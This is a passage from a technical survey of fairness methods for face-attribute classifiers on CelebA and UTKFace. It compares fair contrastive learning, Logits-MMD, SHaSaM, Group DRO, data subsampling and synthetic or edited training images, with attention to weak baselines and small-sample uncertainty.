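Park and colleagues evaluated their method on CelebA's uneven test set, where a plain baseline keeps any advantage it gets from fitting subgroup frequencies. On their best-known task, predicting attractiveness with sex as the sensitive attribute, the method cut the equalized odds gap from 27.8 to 6.5 points and lowered accuracy by half a point. Later papers have reused the same tasks and often the same numbers, so the details of this experiment matter more than usual.

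### Supervised contrastive learning

Contrastive learning trains a classifier in two stages. The first trains an encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers, so that images that belong together get similar lists. In the supervised version, images belong together if they have the same target label. The second stage freezes the encoder and trains a small classifier on its output.

During the first stage the network handles a batch of images at a time, with two random crops of each. Every crop takes a turn as the "anchor". The other crops with the anchor's target label are its positives, and the rest are its negatives. Write z_i for the list of numbers for crop i, and define the similarity score

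s(i, j) = exp(z_i · z_j / τ)

The dot product z_i · z_j is large when the two lists point the same way. The constant τ is 0.1 here, so raising the dot product by 0.1 multiplies the score by e, about 2.7. The loss that training tries to lower is

− Σ_i average over positives p of log [ s(i, p) / Σ_a s(i, a) ]

where a runs over every crop in the batch except i. The fraction grows as the anchor moves closer to its positives and further from everything else.

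Park and colleagues point to two ways in which this loss produces unfair classifiers. One is that positives tend to share the sensitive attribute as well as the target label. In CelebA's training images, 77% of the faces labelled attractive are women, so about 65% of the pairs of attractive faces are of the same sex. A network can therefore lower the loss a little by grouping faces by sex. They prove this for an idealised dataset, but the proof relies on several approximations and, with two classes, assumes a skew of more than four to one. Attractive women outnumber attractive men by only 3.4 to one, so the theorem shows why this is a concern but does not strictly apply to the main task.

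The other cause is that attractive women outnumber attractive men, and so supply more anchors and positives. As a result, their faces carry more weight in the loss and form a tighter cluster that is better separated from the unattractive faces.

### The two changes

The first change is to the negatives. For an anchor showing an attractive woman, the positives are still all attractive faces of both sexes, but the negatives are now only unattractive women. Unattractive men drop out of the denominator altogether, and so do the positives:

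− Σ_i average over positives p of log [ s(i, p) / Σ_n s(i, n) ]

Here n runs over crops with a different target label from i but the same sensitive attribute.

Encoding sex can raise the loss but never lower it. Suppose the network starts to encode sex, which raises the dot product of any two women by 0.1 and lowers that of a woman and a man by 0.1. If the positive is another woman, the numerator and denominator both grow by a factor of 2.7, so the loss doesn't change. If the positive is a man, the numerator shrinks by a factor of 2.7 and the denominator grows by the same factor, so the fraction becomes about seven times smaller and the loss goes up.

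The second change, which Park and colleagues call group-wise normalisation, deals with the numbers. The full loss is

− Σ_g average over anchors i in g of { Σ_b average over positives p in b of log [ s(i, p) / Σ_n s(i, n) ] }

where g runs over the subgroups (attractive women, attractive men and so on) and b over the sensitive groups. Because the loss takes an average within each subgroup before adding up, 19,014 attractive men count for as much as 64,589 attractive women. To check the effect, Park and colleagues divided the test faces into eight subgroups by attractiveness, sex and age, and measured how similar the faces within each subgroup were to one another. The spread of those similarities across subgroups (the standard deviation, after scaling them to sum to one) fell from 0.084 to 0.038.

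Nicollier, Pic and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Open World Regularization for Fair Self-Supervised Learning*, interpret the restricted negatives as a partial version of a more general requirement, that each sensitive group's images have the same distribution in feature space. They prove that if the distributions match exactly, the features carry no information about the sensitive attribute, which is more than equalized odds requires. Any classifier built on such features has a demographic parity gap of zero, which limits accuracy when the label rates differ by sex, as they do for attractiveness.

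### Attractiveness as a target

CelebA's "attractive" label records the opinions of 50 paid men and women aged 20 to 30, recruited in mainland China (*Fairness GAN*, 2018). They marked 67.91% of the women and 27.93% of the men in the training images as attractive (*Through a fair looking-glass*, 2022). The gap by age is about as large. In Park and colleagues' training counts, 62% of the faces labelled young are also labelled attractive, against 15% of the others.

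CelebA's attractiveness label suits experiments on fairness. Just over half of the training faces have the label, and the smallest subgroup has 19,014 images, compared with 1,387 for blond men. A fairness gap measured on attractiveness is therefore much less noisy than one measured on blond hair.

Labelling every woman attractive and every man unattractive would be right for 70% of the training images, while a trained network gets only about 80%. A method that stops a network from relying on sex should therefore lose some accuracy on a test set with the same mix of sexes and labels. Equalized odds also takes the labels as given, since closing the gap only requires the classifier to reproduce the labellers' taste equally well for both sexes.

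### The CelebA results

Park and colleagues built nine tasks from CelebA. The targets were attractiveness, big nose and bags under the eyes, and two of the tasks combined a pair of attributes. The sensitive attributes were sex, age or both. They left out heavy makeup because only 22 men in the test set wear it, so a single face would move the men's true positive rate by 4.5 points.

All the methods used a ResNet-18 encoder (a fairly small standard image network), and the figures are averages over three training runs. The gap is the averaged version of the equalized odds gap. This table shows three of the tasks.

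| | Attractive, sex: gap | Accuracy | Big nose, sex: gap | Accuracy | Attractive, age: gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 27.8 | 79.6% | 17.6 | 84.0% | 16.8 | 79.8% |
| Adversarial training | 24.9 | 77.2% | 14.0 | 82.5% | 14.7 | 74.6% |
| Fair Feature Distillation | 7.4 | 78.0% | 7.3 | 78.0% | 14.9 | 80.0% |
| Ordinary contrastive | 30.5 | 80.5% | 20.7 | 84.6% | 21.7 | 80.1% |
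| Fair contrastive, new negatives only | 11.5 | 79.1% | 7.0 | 82.1% | 13.0 | 79.1% |
| Fair contrastive, both changes | 6.5 | 79.1% | 4.7 | 82.9% | 12.4 | 79.1% |

Ordinary contrastive training was the most accurate method on all three tasks and also the least fair. The new negatives accounted for most of the reduction in the fairness gap, and normalisation narrowed it further without reducing accuracy. But a gap of 12.4 points remained for predicting attractiveness with age as the sensitive attribute.

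When predicting attractiveness with sex as the sensitive attribute, the method was 0.5 points less accurate than plain training and 1.4 points less accurate than ordinary contrastive training, or roughly 100 and 280 of the 19,962 test faces. The 0.5-point loss is no bigger than the standard deviation between runs, but the full method was less accurate than plain training on eight of the nine tasks. Over all nine, it lost 0.7 points of accuracy on average, while the average gap fell from 19.9 to 6.2. The largest loss, 2.3 points, came with sex and age as joint sensitive attributes, where the smallest subgroup (attractive men not labelled young) has 1,719 training images.

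A side experiment shows the trade-off between fairness and accuracy more clearly. Park and colleagues treated sex as known for only some of the people in the training set, and used the fair loss on those images and the ordinary contrastive loss on the rest.

| Share of training images with a sex label | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5 | 80.5% |
| 5% | 23.4 | 80.6% |
| 10% | 20.7 | 80.2% |
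| 25% | 18.7 | 80.0% |
| 50% | 13.4 | 79.3% |
| All | 6.5 | 79.1% |

Most step-to-step changes in accuracy are within the noise, but the overall trade-off on this test set is clear and small: fairness improves by about 24 points while accuracy falls by 1.4. Adding artificial training faces from a separate method, which balance the link between sex and attractiveness, brought the gap down to 4.2 and accuracy back up to 79.6%, the same as plain training.

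The fairness also depends on keeping the encoder frozen. When Park and colleagues let the encoder keep learning in the second stage, with an adversarial penalty meant to help, the gap rose from 6.5 back to 20.5. An encoder trained with the ordinary contrastive loss and then treated the same way ended at 20.0, so almost none of the first stage's benefit remained. Fine-tuning such a network for a new purpose would probably remove the benefit too.

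All these tables omit the accuracy for each subgroup. A gap of 6.5 points and an accuracy of 79.1% could come from a classifier that got better for attractive men or from one that mostly got worse for attractive women.

*Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* independently compares the method with others on its own split of CelebA. On a hair task, the method reached 81.69% accuracy, against 81.28% for plain training, and accuracy for the worse-off sex rose from 77.60% to 78.35%. The accuracy gap between the sexes narrowed only from 6.32 to 5.73 points. On smiling, it narrowed from 2.04 to 1.77, a change well within the standard deviation of 0.52. These results don't contradict the much larger improvements in equalized odds, because accuracy gaps can hide large differences in error rates. The method also lost no accuracy in this independent comparison.

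### Fair Feature Distillation loses accuracy here

Jung and colleagues, who developed Fair Feature Distillation, found that it improved accuracy in predicting attractiveness, but it reduced accuracy on the same task when Park and colleagues reran it.

| | Jung and colleagues | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | balanced | CelebA's own mix |
| Baseline accuracy | 78.33% | 79.6% |
| Accuracy after distillation | 80.15% | 78.0% |
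| Gap, before and after | 21.04, 5.46 | 27.8, 7.4 |
| Network | ShuffleNet, pretrained on ImageNet | ResNet-18 |
| Optimiser and initial learning rate | Adam, 0.001 | SGD, 0.1 |
| Training runs | 4 | 3 |

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled everyday photographs, and Adam and SGD are two standard methods for adjusting a network's weights. Both teams trained for 50 epochs (passes through the training data) and set the fairness penalty's strength to 7.

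The fairness result carried over well, but the accuracy result changed sign. The experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the reversal to the test set alone. However, Zhang and colleagues, whose retraining of the method is discussed in the previous section, saw the same reversal when they scored one set of classifiers on both kinds of test set, so the test set's makeup probably explains a good part of it.

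The rerun looks worse still on the other tasks. By the subgroup counts in *Toward Fairness via Maximum Mean Discrepancy Regularization on Logits Space* (Chung, Chiu and colleagues, 2024), 4,232 of the 19,962 test faces have big noses. A program that always answered "no" would be right 78.8% of the time, which beats the 78.0% for Fair Feature Distillation. Jung and colleagues had chosen the penalty strength of 7 for attractiveness. Park and colleagues apparently kept it for every CelebA task, although they searched for a new setting in each experiment for the adversarial methods. A weaker penalty might well have done better on big noses.

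### A UTKFace training set skewed on purpose

Park and colleagues made their own UTKFace split to control how biased the training data was. The target is gender, and the sensitive attribute is ethnicity or age. The training set always has 10,000 images, with 5,000 of each gender and 5,000 from each sensitive group. Only the link between gender and the sensitive attribute varies, and it is set by a ratio called α.

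| α | Caucasian men | Caucasian women | Other men | Other women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,334 | 1,666 | 1,666 | 3,334 |
| 3 | 3,750 | 1,250 | 1,250 | 3,750 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |

The validation and test sets have 2,400 images each and are balanced. A network that guessed gender from ethnicity alone would be right for 67%, 75% or 80% of the training images as α rises, but for only 50% of the test images at every level. Because this shortcut doesn't help at test time, there is no reason for a fairer model to be less accurate, unlike on CelebA.

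Park and colleagues plot the results but don't tabulate them. With ethnicity as the sensitive attribute, the equalized odds gap widened for the competing methods as the skew α increased. The fair contrastive loss had the smallest gap at all three levels, by a margin that grew with the skew, and its accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary contrastive training. With age as the sensitive attribute, it had the smallest gap and the highest accuracy at all three levels.

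Each subgroup in the test set has 600 images, so an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of a little over one percentage point. The estimates are much more precise than with the 100 images per subgroup that Jung and colleagues seem to have used on UTKFace. Because the skew is artificial, the experiment shows how a method performs under a known bias of a chosen strength, but not how much bias a network would learn from the original dataset.

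### Logits-MMD: a different baseline

Chung and colleagues went back to ordinary one-stage training, with no second network to imitate. Their method, Logits-MMD, adds a penalty on the logits, the raw scores that the network turns into a yes or no. Within each target class, the penalty is the squared maximum mean discrepancy (the distance between two sets of points that Fair Feature Distillation also uses) between the logits of each pair of sensitive groups. If women and men with big noses get the same distribution of logits, they have the same true positive rate at any cut-off. The same holds for the false positive rate among people without big noses.

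On attractiveness and sex, it reached a gap of 2.5 points and an accuracy of 80.8%, better than fair contrastive learning's 6.5 points and 79.1%. But Chung and colleagues state that they took the figures for fair contrastive learning and Fair Feature Distillation from Park and colleagues, while they trained the plain baseline themselves, for 200 epochs and with a different learning rate. Their baseline has an accuracy of 82.6% and a gap of 23.7 points, against 79.6% and 27.8 points in the earlier paper. The better recipe for plain training raised accuracy by 3 points, six times the 0.5 points that fair contrastive learning had lost relative to the earlier baseline.

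Logits-MMD is 1.2 points more accurate than the older plain classifier but 1.8 points less accurate than the one its own team trained. It is better to compare each method with its own team's baseline. Over the seven tasks that both papers report, Logits-MMD loses an average of 1.0 point of accuracy and has an average gap of 4.9, while fair contrastive learning loses 0.8 points and has an average gap of 7.1. Logits-MMD still looks like the fairer method, with about the same loss of accuracy. Chung and colleagues claim an average accuracy improvement of 3.9% over fair contrastive learning, but the figures in their table give an average improvement of one point.

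The weak baseline is also a problem for the original experiment. Its plain classifier reached 79.6% on attractiveness in 2022, below the 81% that Liu and colleagues had already reported when they released CelebA. If a well-trained plain network gets 82.6%, fair contrastive learning is 3.5 points behind it. Better training might improve the fair method as well. A later section covers a relevant 2026 re-test against a carefully tuned baseline.

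On UTKFace, Chung and colleagues changed the task to predicting age and reran every rival themselves. Logits-MMD's lead nearly vanished.

| | Ethnicity: gap | Accuracy | Gender: gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 11.6 | 90.7% | 13.5 | 90.5% |
| Fair contrastive | 5.6 | 90.3% | 3.5 | 90.5% |
| Logits-MMD | 4.8 | 90.0% | 3.2 | 88.5% |

With 100 test images in each subgroup, chance alone moves a subgroup's accuracy by about three points, so neither difference between the two debiasing methods' gaps means much. When gender is the sensitive attribute, the two-point drop in accuracy is at least as large as any fairness gain. Fair contrastive learning did well in this rerun, cutting the gap by half or more with almost no loss of accuracy.

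### SHaSaM: copied rivals

Majee and Iyer's method, SHaSaM, keeps the idea behind the fair contrastive loss but changes which images the network compares. At each step it chooses 16 varied anchors from one subgroup, such as attractive women. It then picks 16 hard positives, the attractive men whose representations are least similar to the anchors', and 16 hard negatives, the unattractive women whose representations are most similar. The loss is positive wherever an image is closer to both the anchors and the negatives than to any positive, and zero elsewhere. All three sets are the same size, so the majority can't dominate a batch.

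| | Attractive, sex: gap | Accuracy | Big nose, sex: gap | Accuracy | Attractive, age: gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair contrastive | 6.5 | 79.1% | 4.7 | 82.9% | 12.4 | 79.1% |
| SHaSaM | 5.5 | 81.3% | 3.3 | 84.7% | 9.9 | 79.6% |

Majee and Iyer mark the fair contrastive row as their own re-implementation, but on all eight tasks the two papers share, its gaps, accuracies and sixteen standard deviations match those of Park and colleagues to the decimal. Independent training runs would not match this closely, so these are almost certainly the numbers Park and colleagues published in 2022. The rows for plain training, adversarial training and Fair Feature Distillation are also identical in the two papers. SHaSaM ran with a different batch size, learning rate, temperature and number of epochs, which could explain some of its lead.

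A second table in the same paper, which follows another team's benchmark, lists the fair contrastive method's accuracy as 77.26% on attractiveness and sex, almost two points below the figure in the main table. This gap is about as large as SHaSaM's accuracy gain over the method.

The best evidence for SHaSaM is its ablation, an experiment that swaps parts of a method in and out. With images chosen at random, the new loss gave a gap of 5.7 and an accuracy of 80.3%. The new way of choosing images, combined with the old fair contrastive loss, gave a gap of 5.9 and an accuracy of 79.0%. Both new parts together gave 5.6 and 81.3%. The fairness gains are under one point in every combination, and most of the improvement is in accuracy.

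SHaSaM's accuracy holds up reasonably well against a stronger baseline. Over the seven tasks that all three papers report, SHaSaM averages 83.2% accuracy with a gap of 5.9 points, while the plain baseline trained by Chung and colleagues averages 83.3% with a gap of 19.2 points. SHaSaM is two points more accurate on big nose with age, but almost three points less accurate on attractiveness with both sensitive attributes. The comparison is rough, but all three teams used CelebA's test faces in the same natural proportions, and the results suggest that a network can get most of the way to equalized odds on these labels with little or no loss of accuracy.

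## Group DRO and the accuracy of the worst subgroup

The experiments so far mostly measured fairness as a gap between groups, which can narrow when a model gets worse for the better-served group. Other researchers try to raise the accuracy of the worst subgroup directly. On CelebA they usually do this for blond-hair classification, where the worst subgroup is nearly always blond men.

The standard method for raising the accuracy of the worst subgroup is Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation). The idea already existed, but *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) showed why it fails on large neural networks and how to make it work.

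### The objective and the subgroup weights

Training adjusts a network's settings, written θ, to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's answers are from the true labels. Write L_g(θ) for the average loss over the training images of subgroup g, n_g for the number of those images and n for the total. Ordinary training solves

minimise over θ: Σ_g (n_g / n) × L_g(θ)

For blond men n_g / n is 0.0085, so their loss hardly counts. Group DRO drops the shares and looks only at the subgroup with the highest loss:

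minimise over θ: max_g L_g(θ)

The name Group DRO comes from an equivalent way of writing the objective. Suppose the test set can contain the four subgroups in any proportions q_g. Its average loss, Σ_g q_g × L_g(θ), is highest when every image comes from the subgroup with the highest loss, so Group DRO minimises the loss on the least favourable mix. This avoids some of the argument over natural and balanced test sets, because a classifier that gets 89% of its worst subgroup right will get at least 89% on any mix of the four, as long as the faces within each subgroup stay similar.

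The algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each subgroup. At each step it picks a subgroup at random, takes an image from it and computes the loss. It multiplies that subgroup's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescales the four weights so that they add up to 1. Then it updates the network as in ordinary training, except that it multiplies the update by q_g.

Suppose that η = 0.1, each subgroup starts with a weight of 25%, and the losses are 0.1 for non-blond women, 0.05 for non-blond men, 0.4 for blond women and 1.5 for blond men. After one update of each subgroup, the weight of blond men rises to 27.5%. After ten, it would be 55% if the losses stayed the same. As the network improves on blond men, their loss falls and their weight stops growing. An earlier algorithm switched directly to whichever subgroup was worst at the moment, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable.

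The method needs to know the sex of everyone in the training images, but not of the people in the test images.

Sagawa and colleagues prove that when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate dips), some set of fixed subgroup weights leads to the same solution as Group DRO. This result doesn't cover neural networks, because their losses aren't convex. For the non-convex case, they give a counterexample with two data points, in which Group DRO reaches a worst loss of 0.6 and every fixed weighting ends up at 1.0.

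### Why it fails on a network that fits its training images perfectly

Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on CelebA under three regimes. The first used ordinary settings for 50 epochs. The second, the "strong penalty" regime, raised the penalty on large weights a thousandfold, which stops the network from fitting every training image. The third stopped training after one epoch.

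| Regime | Method | Worst subgroup, training images | Worst subgroup, test images | Average, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary settings | Baseline | 99.9% | 41.1% | 94.8% |
| | Group DRO | 100.0% | 41.1% | 94.7% |
| Strong penalty | Baseline | 40.4% | 37.8% | 95.8% |
| | Group DRO | 93.4% | 86.7% | 93.5% |
| One epoch | Baseline | 14.2% | 25.0% | 94.6% |
| | Group DRO | 85.1% | 88.3% | 91.8% |

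Under ordinary settings, Group DRO did not improve accuracy on blond men. Both networks classified essentially every training image correctly, including those of blond men, but got only 74 of the 180 test images of blond men right. Once the loss is close to zero on every training image, the average loss and the worst-subgroup loss are both close to zero too, so the weights q_g have almost no effect. The networks memorised the 1,387 training photos of blond men without learning to recognise blond hair on men in new photos.

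A strong penalty forces the network to get some training images wrong. The baseline sacrifices accuracy on blond men, because they account for less than 1% of the average. Group DRO can't do this, and its 93.4% accuracy on the training images mostly carries over to new faces. Regularisation (any technique that keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely) makes the baseline worse on blond men here, and helps only in combination with group DRO.

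Sagawa and colleagues then ran a wider search over penalties and stopping times, and added a third method that samples the four subgroups equally often. They kept the model with the highest worst-subgroup accuracy on the validation split.

| Method | Worst subgroup | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 47.8% | 94.9% |
| Equal sampling | 83.3% | 92.9% |
| Group DRO | 88.9% | 92.9% |

Group DRO improved fairness but lowered accuracy on CelebA's natural test set by two points, or about 400 of its 19,962 faces. It classified 74 more blond men correctly than the baseline, so it classified about 470 fewer faces correctly across the other three subgroups. The tables don't break down this loss by subgroup, but every subgroup's accuracy was at least 88.9%. The true positive rates of men and women therefore differ by at most 11.1 points, as do their false positive rates.

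Accuracy on small subgroups tends to be lower on new images than on training images, so Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to each subgroup's loss, where n_g is the subgroup's size and C is a constant to tune. The added term is about seven times larger for blond men than for non-blond women. On CelebA it raised worst-subgroup accuracy from 86.7% to 87.8%, a difference of two men. They also tested a rough stand-in for the sensitive attribute, replacing "male" with "wearing lipstick" and adding four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 subgroups. Accuracy on the worst of the four real subgroups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with correct labels and 37.8% for the baseline.

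### Throwing most of the data away works almost as well

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, asked whether the added complexity of group DRO was necessary. Their simplest method, subsampling, cuts every subgroup to the size of the smallest and then trains as usual. On CelebA that leaves 5,548 images, 3.4% of the training set. Reweighting keeps all the images but draws from the subgroups equally often, like the equal sampling above. They also tried versions that balance only blond and non-blond images, which need no sex labels in training.

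For each method, Idrissi and colleagues ran 50 random combinations of settings five times each and kept the combination with the highest worst-subgroup accuracy on the validation split.

| Method | Sex labels in training | Worst-subgroup accuracy on CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | no | 79.7% ± 3.7 |
| Subsampling by hair colour | no | 79.9% ± 3.3 |
| Reweighting by hair colour | no | 82.9% ± 2.2 |
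| Reweighting by subgroup | yes | 84.3% ± 1.8 |
| Subsampling by subgroup | yes | 85.6% ± 2.3 |
| Group DRO | yes | 86.9% ± 1.1 |

Subsampling finished 1.3 points behind Group DRO, but the differences among the three methods that use sex labels were not statistically significant. Subsampling is also much faster, with a median of 5 minutes per epoch across four datasets against 39 for Group DRO, and it is less sensitive to training settings. When Idrissi and colleagues removed strong penalties and early stopping, Group DRO lost 10.3 points on average over the four datasets and subgroup reweighting lost 12, but subsampling lost only 1.5. Reweighting has the same problem as Group DRO, because weights stop mattering once the network has memorised the training images. Subsampling instead removes the images that make the shortcut useful.

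Group DRO was clearly better on one of the four datasets, which consists of sentence pairs where the misleading clue appears in only a small share of the examples. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that balancing works best when the spurious correlation dominates the data, as it does on CelebA. Their main table lists only worst-subgroup accuracy, so it doesn't show how much average accuracy each method lost.

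Ordinary training reached 79.7% on the worst subgroup in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, against 47.8% in Sagawa and colleagues', although both teams used the same kind of network and the same rule for choosing the model. Idrissi and colleagues also searched over learning rates and batch sizes, which probably explains much of the difference. With the stronger baseline, Group DRO's lead shrank from 41 points to 7. Group DRO's own score varies little between papers, and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) lists it at 89.3%, with an average of 92.6%. Baseline scores on the same 180 men range much more widely, from 30.6% in *HSFM* to Idrissi and colleagues' 79.7%. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, likewise found that many debiasing methods, from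 a set that includes Group DRO, don't reliably beat a well-tuned baseline.

### Where the group labels matter most

All of the scores above depend on knowing the sex of the people in the validation split. Idrissi and colleagues tested models chosen without that information, using average validation accuracy instead. Their figures are worst-subgroup test accuracies averaged over two image and two text datasets, so the effect on CelebA alone may be larger or smaller.

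| Method | Chosen by worst-subgroup accuracy | Chosen by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| Reweighting by subgroup | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| Subsampling by subgroup | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 65.6% |

Ordinary training with a well-chosen model reaches higher worst-group accuracy (73.5%) than Group DRO with a badly chosen one (65.6%). Using group labels in the validation split raised the baseline by 15.6 points, and switching to Group DRO, which needs group labels for the entire training set, added 7 more. Model selection also requires far fewer labels, since CelebA's validation split is about an eighth the size of its training split.

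On CelebA, average validation accuracy barely reflects how a model does on blond men, who appear in only 182 of the validation images. Worst-subgroup accuracy does reflect it, but is then measured on just those 182 images, and a real project might have far fewer. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, re-tested several methods, including Group DRO, with little data and a validation split as skewed as the training set. The scarcity of minority images made hyperparameter tuning and model selection unreliable. They point out that earlier evaluations, such as the one by Sagawa and colleagues, often had plenty of minority images in validation, either by design or because the dataset was huge. Sagawa and colleagues had deliberately balanced the validation split of their bird dataset, and warned that tuning on a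 skewed one would be noisier.

### How much 180 blond men can show

With 180 blond men in the test split, one image moves the score by 0.56 points. The CelebA scores of Sagawa and colleagues are all whole numbers of men: 47.8% is 86 of them, 83.3% is 150 and 88.9% is 160. If a classifier's true accuracy on blond men is p, the standard error of the measured figure is

√( p × (1 − p) / 180 )

At p = 85%, the standard error is 2.7 points, so nineteen out of twenty such test sets would give an accuracy between about 80% and 90%.

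That applies to a single classifier. Two classifiers tested on the same men make many of the same mistakes, so the difference between their scores depends only on the men on whom they disagree. If they disagree on d men, the standard error of the difference in their counts is about √d. In the results of Sagawa and colleagues, Group DRO classifies ten more men correctly than equal sampling does. With 20 disagreements that lead would be 2.2 standard errors, which is fairly convincing, but with 60 it would be only 1.3. Papers rarely publish the number of disagreements. Group DRO's 74-man lead over their own baseline is convincing whatever that number is, but its 1.3-point difference from subsampling amounts to about two men, too few to show a real difference.

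The "±" figures of Idrissi and colleagues only measure how much the score varies between training runs tested on the same 180 images, so they leave out the uncertainty from testing on so few.

Even the formula probably understates the standard error, because it treats the images as independent. CelebA has about twenty photos per person, and if the network misclassifies a blond man in one photo, it may well misclassify him in others. If the 180 images came from 60 men, and the network were always right or always wrong about a given man, the standard error would be 4.6 points.

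### Filling the rare subgroup with generated images

Subsampling and Group DRO can only use the images of blond men already in the training set. Several teams have instead tried to generate more, first with GANs, an older kind of image generator, and more recently with diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise step by step.

*Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* (Basu, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of generating synthetic images of each subgroup with Stable Diffusion, a public diffusion model. The first prompts the model for, say, a male person with blond hair. The second fine-tunes the model on real images of each subgroup before prompting it, using LoRA, which trains only a small add-on to the model. The third, DreamBooth, ties a new code word to a set of training images, so that the model can imitate them when a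 prompt includes that word. The fourth, Clustered DreamBooth, sorts each subgroup into sets of similar images and trains a separate model for each set, up to 20 per subgroup.

Each method generated 5,000 images per subgroup, and an automatic filter kept the best 75%. Basu and colleagues trained a classifier on these generated images alone, then retrained only its last layer on the real ones. They repeated the experiments with training sets in which 99.9% of the images fit the stereotype, so nearly all the CelebA faces were blond women or non-blond men. On UTKFace, the classifier predicted gender and the sensitive attribute was age, with children up to 10 and adults from 20. Their standard UTKFace training set was already deliberately skewed, with 5,730 women, 934 boys, 636 girls and 103 men.

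| Worst-subgroup accuracy | CelebA, standard | CelebA, 99.9% skewed | UTKFace, standard | UTKFace, 99.9% skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 47.8% | 31.7% | 74.3% | 31.0% |
| Group DRO | 88.9% | 27.2% | 81.6% | 30.5% |
| Prompts only | 76.4% | 77.1% | 62.0% | 67.8% |
| LoRA | 82.3% | 73.5% | 68.6% | 64.5% |
| DreamBooth | 82.1% | 78.8% | 57.9% | 66.9% |
| Clustered DreamBooth | 84.1% | 81.8% | 76.0% | 60.5% |

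The argument for generated images depends on the results in the skewed columns. Group DRO did worse than the baseline when it had almost no blond men to learn from, presumably because putting a large weight on a handful of photos only helps the network memorise them. Clustered DreamBooth lost just over two points. It generated the missing blond men with models trained on blond women, by leaving the learned code word out of the prompt and asking for a man.

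The generated images look less impressive on the standard CelebA training set. The figures for the baseline and Group DRO match those of Sagawa and colleagues to the decimal, so the comparison again uses the weak baseline. Idrissi and colleagues got 79.7% from ordinary training. Images from prompts alone would fall short of that, and Clustered DreamBooth would beat it by about four points. The best variant on CelebA, at 88.8%, trained on the generated images first and then fine-tuned the whole network on a balanced subset of real photos, which is a form of subsampling.

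Average accuracy is harder to judge because the paper's column of averages mixes two measures. Basu and colleagues describe it as an average over the subgroups, but the CelebA baseline is listed at 94.9% with 47.8% on its worst subgroup. Even if the other three subgroups scored 100%, the average over the four would be less than 87%. The baseline figure must instead be an average over the test set in its natural proportions, so it isn't comparable with the 88.4% for Clustered DreamBooth.

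The approach performs poorly on UTKFace. On the standard training set, three of the four methods scored 6 to 16 points lower on the worst subgroup than a baseline trained without generated images. Clustered DreamBooth beat the baseline by 1.7 points on the worst subgroup but had a lower average accuracy, 83.5% against 84.5%. Group DRO beat all of these on both measures. Basu and colleagues inspected the images and found that the girls generated by plain DreamBooth covered only a narrow range of ages and backgrounds, and that clustering restored some variety.

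Under extreme skew, every generator easily beat the UTKFace baseline, but fine-tuning the generator now made results worse, and prompts alone did best. Basu and colleagues had to generate images of girls with models trained on boys, and many of the results were greyscale, showed boys or looked nothing like the dataset. The filter let them through because, with hardly any real photos of girls for comparison, it could only check whether a picture matched its description.

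All these methods need subgroup labels to know what to generate. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) instead sorts the images of each hair colour into clusters by visual similarity, uses a diffusion model to make extra images for the small clusters, and retrains the last layer using a balanced generated set. Worst-subgroup accuracy on CelebA was 85.7%, about the same as subsampling with full labels. Luo, Zhao and Liu report that 98.2% of CelebA images fell into clusters that match the true subgroups, but blond men are so rare that the remaining 1.8% could include all of them, so worst-subgroup accuracy is the better evidence.

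### Editing instead of generating

A generated face differs from the training photos in many ways besides the one that matters, such as lighting, pose and grain. Editing an existing photo avoids much of this unwanted variation. In Delzer and Bender's comparison, the most consistently effective method added edited copies of training images, each changed just enough to flip the classifier's answer.

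*BiasEdit* (Seo, Park and colleagues, 2026) automated the whole process. A vision-language model lists keywords for every training image. For each class, a statistical test then selects the keyword that is more common in that class than elsewhere and most informative about the label. In a face dataset where all the young people were women and all the old people were men, it selected "woman" for young and "man" for old. A text-guided image editor then turns a young woman into a young man or an old woman, and the edited copies join the originals in the training set.

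On that dataset, using edited images raised accuracy on faces that break the pattern from 38.0% to 62.5%, while accuracy on faces that fit it fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Seo and colleagues also tried generated images in place of edited ones. The mean of the two accuracies was 68.6% for the baseline, 62.0% with generated images and 80.7% with edited ones. They did not fine-tune the generator on the dataset, so the comparison is slightly unfair to generation, but the result is consistent with the trouble Basu and colleagues had on UTKFace.

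Earlier papers on these benchmarks chose the final model by its accuracy on the pattern-breaking test images. Seo and colleagues report results both that way and with an ordinary validation split. Choosing on the test images raised accuracy on those images from 38.0% to 44.0% for the baseline, from 62.5% to 71.3% for BiasEdit and from 39.2% to 57.5% for the rival method SelecMix. It also lowered SelecMix's accuracy on the faces that fit the pattern from 92.2% to 62.7%.

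Seo and colleagues trained classifiers to predict smiling on CelebA, using a training set in which smiling went with being young and female, and not smiling with being older and male. They did not test blond hair or UTKFace. The baseline's accuracy was 96.6% on a test set with the same skew and 46.9% on the worst subgroup. BiasEdit reached 96.5% and 63.4%, and the best of the seven other debiasing methods reached 53.8% on the worst subgroup. The improvement came with almost no loss of average accuracy, but 63.4% is still not far above the 50% expected from random guessing.

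## Fine-tuning only the last layer on a balanced set

Fairness penalties can fail in the same way as Group DRO when a network classifies every training image correctly, because the network then treats the groups equally on those images even if it doesn't on new ones.

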